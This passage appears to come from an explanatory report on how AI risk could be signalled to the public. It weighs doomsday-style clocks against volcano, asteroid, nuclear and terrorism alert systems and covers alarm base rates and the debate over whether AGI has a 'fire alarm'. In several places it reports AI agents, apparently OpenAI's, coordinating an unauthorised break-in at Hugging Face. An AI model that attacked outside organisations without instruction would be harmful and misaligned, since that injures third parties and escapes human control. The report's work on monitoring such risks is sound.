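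A single number also mixes causes. *The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine*, from Faster, Please!, a newsletter in favour of faster technological progress, objects that the Bulletin combines nuclear weapons, climate change, biotechnology, misinformation, authoritarianism and AI into one countdown. If the nuclear danger had eased by ten seconds in 2025 and the danger from AI had grown by 14, the hand would have moved the same four seconds as if AI had played no part. The Bulletin publishes a separate text on each danger, which helps, but it doesn't say how many seconds each one accounts for. In a passage that Science Japan quotes, the board gave "this failure of leadership" as its reason for the 2026 setting, so the setting is partly an estimate of danger and partly a criticism of politicians.

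IMD has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its March 2026 review discussed job cuts at the payments company Block, the risk that automation poses to women's jobs, and chip exports to Saudi Arabia. These may matter, but they are not signs that AI is escaping human control. The review also noted that the European Union had begun to enforce its AI Act, which by Wade's reasoning should have moved the hand back. IMD reported only the overall change, which was two minutes forward.

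The newsletter also objects that the Bulletin treats AI mainly as a danger and gives it little credit for reducing other risks, for example by helping to balance electricity grids that run on wind and solar power. This objection is only partly fair, because the board's text mentions AI's contributions to biology. But a clock that counted both harms and benefits would be even harder to interpret, since a better battery could offset a dangerous weapon.

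The closer a clock is to midnight, the less it can move to show that things have got worse. In 1949 a single Soviet test moved the Doomsday Clock by four minutes. An event of the same importance could not move it that far today, because less than a minute and a half remains. The Bulletin now moves the clock by seconds, and its last three moves were ten seconds, one second and four seconds. It can always make smaller moves, but then their sizes can't be compared with those of earlier ones. IMD's clock can make about six more moves of average size before it reaches midnight.

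A clock that is set once or twice a year can miss a crisis. The Doomsday Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when nuclear war was probably closer than at any other time. It next moved in 1963, back to 12 minutes, after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The clock can reasonably be defended as a description of long-term danger, which the treaty did reduce, but that means nobody should rely on it as an alarm.

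IMD's clock had a comparable test in 2026. In March, IMD named developments that could move the clock next, including agents that run continuously with little oversight and models that coordinate with other AI systems. That summer, OpenAI's agents coordinated their break-in at Hugging Face. By early September, the clock had not moved. IMD broke no promise, since it had listed these developments as things to watch, not fixed conditions, and its settings are usually months apart. But outsiders can't tell whether IMD thought the break-in counted.

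No event could prove a clock setting wrong, either. The superforecasters' doubts about AI at the Mathematical Olympiad earned them a bad score, but a clock can't be scored this way because the world would look the same whether the right setting was 18 minutes or 25. If no catastrophe happens, the warning may have helped to prevent it, or there may never have been much danger. Any warning about a rare disaster has this weakness to some extent. IMD could reduce it by publishing a few checkable predictions with each setting, such as how long a task AI agents will be able to complete by the next setting.

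Defenders of the clocks reply that such criticism misunderstands what the clocks are for. Mint calls the Doomsday Clock "not a prediction, but a call to action", and IMD says its numbers are meant to highlight trends and start discussions. On this view the setting is a summary judgement, and the reasons behind it matter more than the number. This is a good defence of the Bulletin, which openly wants to change policy, but a weaker one for a monitor, which people need to trust to report good news as readily as bad.

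The makers of a clock have some reason to keep moving it, because a clock that stays still makes a dull headline. The Bulletin has sometimes resisted this, as in 2024, when it left the hand at 90 seconds to midnight. Mawson (2026), in *'AI helped push us to 85 seconds to midnight'*, counts 27 changes since 1947, eight of them backwards. IMD has moved its clock four times, always forwards. That may be the right judgement about 2024 to 2026, but IMD would be more convincing if it stated in advance what would make it move the hand back.

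### Do clocks change minds or policy?

If a clock is meant to make people pay attention and act, its makers should be able to show that it does. There is little evidence of this. IMD says that the Doomsday Clock "has been effective in raising awareness about nuclear risks", but it cites no study. The clock is famous enough to appear in songs by the Clash and the Who, in the graphic novel *Watchmen* and in an episode of the television series *Madam Secretary*, but people can recognise it without knowing any more about nuclear weapons.

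In the 1980s the economist Joel Slemrod used the clock's setting to measure fear of nuclear war, and found that Americans saved less when the hand was closer to midnight. People who expect a war may see less point in saving. But the crises that moved the hand were also in the news, so the result doesn't show that the clock itself influenced anyone.

The clock's effect on policy is even harder to find, because policy also affects the clock's setting. The Bulletin moved the hand back in 1963, 1972, 1988 and 1991, each time after the United States and the Soviet Union signed an arms control agreement. A researcher who compared the settings with the treaties would find a strong connection, but mostly because the Bulletin was reacting to the treaties.

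The yearly announcement allows a better test because the Bulletin sets the date in advance. Pollsters could compare people they happened to interview just before that date with people they interviewed just after. Both groups would have lived through the same year, so a difference in their fear of nuclear war or AI would probably come from the announcement and its news coverage. Repeating the poll a month later would show whether the difference lasted.

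IMD could run an experiment at any time by randomly showing some people the clock, others a paragraph with the same reasons but no clock, and the rest nothing. The paragraph group is needed because the reasons alone might raise concern just as much. If half of people normally call AI a serious danger, about 1,600 people per group would be enough to reliably detect a rise to 55%. The survey should also ask people what "18 minutes to midnight" means. If many think it refers to a date, the clock is misleading them, even if it also makes them more concerned.

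Repeating the experiment each year would also help to settle the worry that constant warnings lose their effect. The Doomsday Clock has moved away from midnight only once since 1991, in 2010. People who have heard several times that the world is closer to catastrophe than ever may stop listening, and if they do, each year's announcement should have less effect than the last. Until someone measures this, a monitor has little basis for choosing a clock over alert levels, grades or a plain sentence.

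## What other warning formats could be used, and would they lead to action?

Neither clock has a published rule for moving its hands, and the settings don't indicate what anyone should do. People who warn the public about volcanoes, asteroids, nuclear accidents and terrorism have dealt with the same problems, with mixed success.

### Volcano alert levels

American volcanologists describe a volcano's state with one of four words. "Normal" means it is quiet, and "Advisory" means it is showing more unrest than usual. "Watch" means the unrest is growing and an eruption has become more likely, or that an eruption has begun but poses little danger. "Warning" means a hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected. The Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcano alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes* lists these definitions beside a set of colours for pilots, whose main concern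 is ash. The US Geological Survey took "watch" and "warning" from weather alerts, which emergency managers already knew.

"Advisory" can also mean that a volcano has calmed after a higher level but that scientists are still watching it closely, so they can lower the level without declaring the danger over. A volcano with too few instruments is coded "unassigned" instead of green, and after a period of unrest it goes back to "unassigned" without passing through green. An AI monitor that hasn't seen a company's newest models could also use "unassigned" instead of reporting that nothing unusual is happening.

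Volcanic alerts often come too late or not at all. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) compared alert levels with 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. The observatory never raised the level in 39% of cases, and in another 39% it did so only after the eruption had started. Only 19% of the eruptions had a suitable alert beforehand. About a third of all the alerts ended without an eruption, but Winson and her colleagues consider those alerts appropriate because the volcanoes did show unrest.

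The 19% partly reflects the many small eruptions of volcanoes that erupt often. For larger eruptions, the share was about 30%. At volcanoes without real-time sensors on the ground nearby, at least 80% of the alerts came late or never. Three or four seismometers, together with satellite positioning and gas measurements, were enough to improve noticeably on this.

Some countries attach advice to each volcano alert level, such as how far people should stay from the crater or when they should leave. In the Philippines, scientists drew up a five-level scale in 1991, as activity at Mount Pinatubo increased, to communicate more easily with local officials. The officials evacuated tens of thousands of people before the main eruption.

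### The Torino scale

Astronomers rate threatening asteroids from 0 to 10 on the Torino scale. The rating depends on both the chance of the asteroid hitting Earth and the energy of the impact, according to The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)*. A small rock that is certain to burn up in the atmosphere is therefore rated 0.

The scale's best test in years was the asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reviewed the response for NASA. By 28 January, three centres in the United States and Europe had separately put the chance of an impact in December 2032 at 1% or more. The asteroid also seemed to be over 50 metres wide, which was enough for level 3. At 1%, NASA had to notify other American agencies, and the International Asteroid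 Warning Network (IAWN) had to notify other countries. The chance peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell below 1% two days later. IAWN (2025) then put it at 0.004% in its final notice.

It is normal for the estimated chance of an impact to rise and then suddenly fall. Early observations leave a wide range of possible paths, and Earth covers a small part of that range. As new observations narrow the range, Earth covers a larger share of it, so the estimated chance goes up. Once the range no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

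NASA tells the public to expect this. Its description of level 3, which IFLScience's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 is level 3 on the Torino scale* quotes, states that new observations will most likely return the asteroid to level 0. It also advises the public and officials to pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away. When the chance fell, nobody had to explain the alert as a mistake. The only asteroid that ever rated higher was Apophis, which reached level 4 in 2004 and later went down to 1 and then 0, according to The Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?*

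Even so, fixed thresholds can exaggerate small disagreements. At first, the European centres put the asteroid 2024 YR4 at level 1 and NASA put it at level 0, although their estimates differed by less than 20%. Anthropic and METR had a similar dispute over whether Anthropic's research had sped up by "a factor of 2". The astronomers publish the probability along with the level, so anyone can see how close an estimate is to the threshold.

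AI monitors can copy the published threshold, the list of people who must be told when it is crossed, and the practice of announcing that most alerts will come to nothing. The calculation has no equivalent for AI, because no law of physics predicts where AI is heading.

### Nuclear accidents and the terrorism colours

The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990. It runs from 1, a minor anomaly, to 7, a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. The public criteria cover harm to people and the environment, the loss of barriers against radiation, and the failure of safety systems. The country where the event happened assigns the rating.

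The scale describes events after they have begun, so it is a poor alarm. Japanese regulators first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, then raised the rating to 5 six days later and to 7 in April. By then, people living nearby had long since left. A similar scale for AI incidents would still be useful, because it would let the public compare the break-in at Hugging Face with the next incident. It would not show how fast AI was improving, and a dangerous model that had not yet caused an incident would have no rating.

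The US government introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with five levels from green to red. The national level never went below yellow, the middle one, so after a few years yellow just meant an ordinary day. Officials based changes on secret intelligence, so outsiders could not check whether a change was justified. In 2004 the government raised the level for financial buildings in New York, New Jersey and Washington, but much of the information behind the decision turned out to be three or four years old. Whatever the colour, the government mostly advised the public to be vigilant.

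In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with alerts that describe a particular threat, recommend steps to take and expire on a set date unless the department renews them.

| Format | What decides the level | Advice | Does the level come down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano alert levels | Published descriptions, which scientists apply | Part of the level in some countries | Yes, and the definitions provide for it |
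| Torino scale | Calculated chance and energy of an impact | Tells the public and officials when to pay attention | Yes, usually to 0 |
| Nuclear event scale | Published criteria, which the country applies afterwards | None | A rating can change, but the event stays on record |
| US terrorism colours | Officials' reading of secret intelligence | Much the same at every level for the public | Never below yellow nationally |

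The alerts that replaced the colour-coded terrorism warnings also rely on intelligence that has to stay secret, but people can learn from them what to do and when the alert will end. Secrecy alone therefore doesn't explain why the colour-coded warnings failed. This matters for AI because monitors will also have evidence they can't publish.

### Warning signals that AI already has

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, has two levels that work as public signals. In the 2025 version, a model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February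 2026, and in September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model.

These levels measure progress in particular skills. They have published definitions and a required response, which is more than either clock has, but OpenAI decides when a model has reached a level, and only OpenAI has to respond. The levels don't include advice for a hospital or a power company on what to do when a model reaches Critical. A model's level also can't come down the way a volcano's does, because a model that can break into computers keeps that ability. Better safeguards can reduce the danger, so a public signal should show the ability and the remaining risk separately.

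Different companies' thresholds are hard to compare. Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI research is two years of progress in one year. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold in the same area was a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Both companies could truthfully report that they were below their thresholds while one was progressing twice as fast as the other.

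The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index measures companies' conduct. In the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on matters such as how they assess risks, what they disclose and whether they have a plan for controlling very capable AI. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or slightly lower. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe. Readers understand school grades immediately, and a company can improve its grade by changing what it does. But a company's grade can rise while its models become more dangerous. This edition also doesn't cover how the companies behaved after the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened later.

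The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) proposes "signposts" that governments could use to measure progress. The federation, a policy organisation, held a forum with about 80 officials, researchers and others at the US Capitol in September 2025. The report suggests watching for AI that can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or contribute meaningfully to military and strategic decisions. Participants also wanted governments to look for a rise in bioweapons activity as AI improves, which would be a sign of misuse. The Future of Life Institute helped organise and pay for the forum, so the signposts and the grades do not come from entirely separate sources.

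The signposts are closer than benchmark scores to what governments care about, but they have no numerical thresholds. One official could conclude from Anthropic's rating that Claude leads 26% of its AI research that AI had automated a substantial part of research, while another could conclude that it was far from doing so, and they could not use the report to settle the disagreement.

### How often would an alarm be right?

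Suppose there is a 2% chance in any quarter of a dangerous change in AI, such as a model that can run a research programme without people. Suppose also that a warning signal catches 80% of such changes, and misfires in 10% of the quarters without one. In 1,000 quarters there would be 20 dangerous changes, and the signal would catch 16. It would also go off in 98 of the 980 harmless quarters. Of the 114 alarms, only 16 would be real:

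16 / (16 + 98) ≈ 14%

So an alarm from a fairly good signal would mean about a one-in-seven chance of danger. Most alarms would be false because harmless quarters are so much more common than dangerous ones. This table shows how that chance changes with a different signal or a rule that combines several signals.

| Rule for sounding the alarm | Chance that an alarm is real | Dangerous changes caught |
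|---|---|---|
| The signal above | 14% | 80% |
| A signal that catches every dangerous change | 17% | 100% |
| A signal that misfires 2% of the time | 45% | 80% |
| Two signals, both of which must go off | 57% | 64% |
| Three signals, at least two of which must go off | 40% | 90% |

Reducing misfires therefore helps much more than catching the last few dangerous changes. Requiring at least two of the three signals to fire looks best here, but the figures for combined signals assume that the signals misfire independently. If all three relied on the same flawed benchmark, they would misfire together, and combining them would be little better than using a single signal.

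People will also interpret the same alarm differently if they start from different beliefs. After the alarm, someone who thought a dangerous change had a 0.2% chance per quarter should raise that estimate to under 2%, while someone who started at 10% should raise it to 47%. Both are being reasonable, and improving how the alarm looks or sounds would not make them agree.

A 14% chance can still be a good reason to act. Meteorologists have long used a simple rule to decide when a farmer should protect a crop from frost, and it works here too. Act if

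p > C / L

where p is the probability of the danger, C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it would avoid. If a precaution would avoid $50 billion of damage, a 14% chance justifies spending up to about $7 billion. If it would avoid only half of that damage, the limit is $3.5 billion.

Under this rule, the alarm changes the decision only for precautions that cost between about $225 million and $7 billion. In a quarter without an alarm, the chance of a dangerous change falls to about 0.45%, which still justifies spending up to about $225 million to avoid the $50 billion loss, so a cheaper precaution is worth taking every quarter. A precaution that costs more than $7 billion isn't worth taking even when the alarm goes off.

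The Federation of American Scientists recommends several "no-regrets" measures, which would be useful whether or not AGI is near. They include training government testers, rehearsing emergencies and setting up secure ways for companies to report incidents. These measures are probably cheap enough to justify without an alarm. Stopping the world's largest training runs would cost far more, and a government would need stronger evidence than one signal with a one-in-seven chance of being right.

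### A quarterly bulletin, as an illustration

Here is how a monitor could put these lessons into a short bulletin. No such bulletin exists, and the readings are invented.

| Indicator | Trigger | Reading this quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the best score on Epoch's index over the past year | More than 21 points | 17 points |
| Share of real research tasks of four to eight hours that AI agents finish alone, at the median company | More than 50% | 41% |
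| Break-ins at outside organisations by AI agents that nobody told to attack, confirmed by an outside investigator | One or more | 1 |

We have not assigned a warning level this quarter. Only one trigger has gone off, but we have not tested the newest models from two of the five largest developers, so we can't call the quarter normal.

*Confidence:* High for the index, which combines many tests. Low for the research tasks, because the companies choose and time the tasks themselves.

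*Not seen:* Unreleased models at two developers, the computing power behind the newest models, and any incidents that companies have kept to themselves.

We will investigate the break-in and publish our findings within 30 days. If two triggers go off, we will raise the level, every developer will let us test its newest model within 30 days, and governments will start the response they have rehearsed. We will lower the level after two quarters in a row with fewer than two triggers.

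The first trigger is one and a half times the recent pace of 14 points a year. The bulletin requires two triggers because one is weak evidence. If the signals are independent and have the error rates above, the chance of danger when exactly one of the three triggers is set off is only about 0.8%, lower than the monitor's initial 2%. A real change would usually set off at least two. The break-in still needs an investigation because of the harm it did, whatever it implies about progress.

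Nobody knows the error rates of these indicators. Winson and her colleagues could check alert levels against 194 eruptions, but AI has not yet had a change of the kind the bulletin is meant to detect. A monitor can at least estimate how often a trigger gives false alarms by applying it to past quarters. If the trigger would have gone off in four of the last ten quarters and nothing dangerous followed, it is probably too sensitive. The monitor should publish this check before the first bulletin, because it will not yet have issued any alarms that it might want to defend.

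The second and third indicators also depend on companies' cooperation. A company that wanted to keep the level down could count easier tasks as failures or delay reporting a break-in. That is a reason to have one indicator that outsiders can measure themselves, and to publish the list of what the monitor did not see.

### Is there a fire alarm for AGI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2017 that no event before AGI would make people act together. His essay, *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it only 10% of the time. In five out of eight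 groups of three students, nobody reacted.

Yudkowsky concluded that people in a group fear looking foolish more than they doubt the danger. In his view, a fire alarm helps mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so anyone can leave without embarrassment. The alarm has this effect even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is stronger evidence of a fire.

Yudkowsky expected signs that AGI was near to remain open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, many people concluded that chess had been easier than they thought, and they could say the same about any later achievement. The people who know most can also be wrong until very late. Yudkowsky noted that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. Anyone outside the leading project knows even less, because the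 date depends on the best ideas in the field, not the average ones.

Yudkowsky also described a panel of well-known AI researchers who agreed that AGI was very far off. He recalled asking them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He argued that if they could not say what was impossible in two years, they had little basis for confidence about the next few decades. He thought people should start work on safety at once instead of waiting for a sign.

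Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, agreed with about half of this. Grace (2021) objected that even real fire alarms don't work as Yudkowsky described. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people who sat with calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks alarms help in more ordinary ways. They wake people up and make an unbearable noise, and in schools and offices someone in authority insists that everyone leave.

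More importantly, she doubts that people need a single decisive moment. In her account, concern usually builds step by step. For example, someone mentions a smell, another person goes to look, and a few people risk embarrassment by calling it a fire. Concern about recombinant DNA and the ozone layer also grew without an event that convinced everyone at once. A small group of scientists worried about experiments with recombinant DNA before their colleagues met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on precautions. Others were investigating damage to the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976 and countries began to ban the chemicals responsible.

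Grace also pointed out that people build fire alarms and decide in advance how much smoke should set them off and what everyone should do, at a time when caution doesn't look like fear. She suggested that institutions could do the same for AI. A commenter on her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, replied that this partly supports Yudkowsky. If alarms are rare because they are costly to set up, then most dangers lack a shared signal to act, which is bad. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay added that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood.

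### The warnings of autumn 2026

A rough test came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within minutes Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Coxon's post had over 150 million views by the time the Los Angeles Times published *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026), an opinion column that welcomed the warning.

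Politicians who seldom agree with each other responded. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, demanded a ban on superintelligent AI and a worldwide pause in development. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman and close ally of Donald Trump, asked for a special session of the House of Representatives on AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies promised to do better on safety, and by the end of the month six companies had signed the voluntary White House Accord.

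The warnings became more urgent in November. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, as expecting runaway AI progress in 2027. Paul Christiano, speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Most people who worry about such outcomes still expected them to be years away.

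Grace's account explains much of this. Concern grew in steps, and it grew partly because individuals risked their reputations. She had written that a statement by a famous scientist was more like a fire alarm than any technical result was, because someone else was taking responsibility for the judgement. Coxon was not famous, but he gave up a job at a leading company, and Hubinger's reply made it easier for others to agree. METR's report on Anthropic was far better evidence, but it came out two days after the midterm elections, when most news was about the results.

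Yudkowsky was right that the evidence would stay open to dispute. Soon after METR's report, OpenAI published data on its own models that showed only a small increase in the pace of progress, on a measure similar to METR's. Critics who doubt that AI progress will run away could point to that data and to the evidence Anthropic had removed from METR's report. People who were already alarmed could answer that Anthropic might be ahead of OpenAI.

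People also disagreed about what to do, and a fire alarm works mainly because people already agree on that. When the bell rings in a school, everyone knows to go outside. In September, the proposals included a worldwide pause, a special session of Congress and a voluntary pledge. The public response showed that a warning can reach millions of people and members of both parties without an agreed sign that AGI is near. It did not show that such a warning leads to a binding rule, although Congress had had less than three months to pass one.

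The number of views is also weak evidence that people changed their minds. It includes people who scrolled past the post and repeat views by the same person, and it doesn't separate the effect of the post from that of the break-in at Hugging Face, which was already in the news. A poll before and after the post would have been much more informative.

Without a plan, attention can also lead to bad decisions. Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that if governments did not monitor AI, unpleasant surprises would push them into "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". A government that had already decided what to do at each alert level could act quickly without writing its rules during a scare.

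### Could a warning speed up the race?

News of fast progress may also encourage rivals to go faster. A company that learns its competitor has doubled its pace has a reason to spend more on computing power and less time on testing, and investors might demand that it do so. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework let the company adjust its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a warning about one company could lead another to loosen its rules.

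Governments can react in the same way. The Federation of American Scientists' report distinguishes conflict caused by military use of AI from conflict over AI itself, in which one country takes risky steps to catch up with another or hold it back. Participants at the forum thought competition between companies was driving the race more than governments were, but warned that this could change as AI became more important to national security. Exaggerated warnings have had such effects before. In the late 1950s, many American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful, but by then the "missile gap" had helped to build support for a large American missile programme.

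Nobody has measured how much AI monitors add to this pressure. Companies already watch one another closely, and a rival's new product probably worries them more than a report does. For example, Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release in 2022. The risk is greater when a monitor reveals something about unreleased models, because competitors could not have learned it by using a product.

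A monitor can limit the damage by reporting the pace across several companies without naming the fastest or explaining how any of them achieved it. But withholding the name would weaken the pressure on the company that most needs watching. With so few leading developers, its rivals could often guess which one it was, so the public would lose information that competitors already had. The monitor should name the company when a finding would embarrass it but be of little technical use to its rivals, for example if it has crossed a safety threshold without announcing it.
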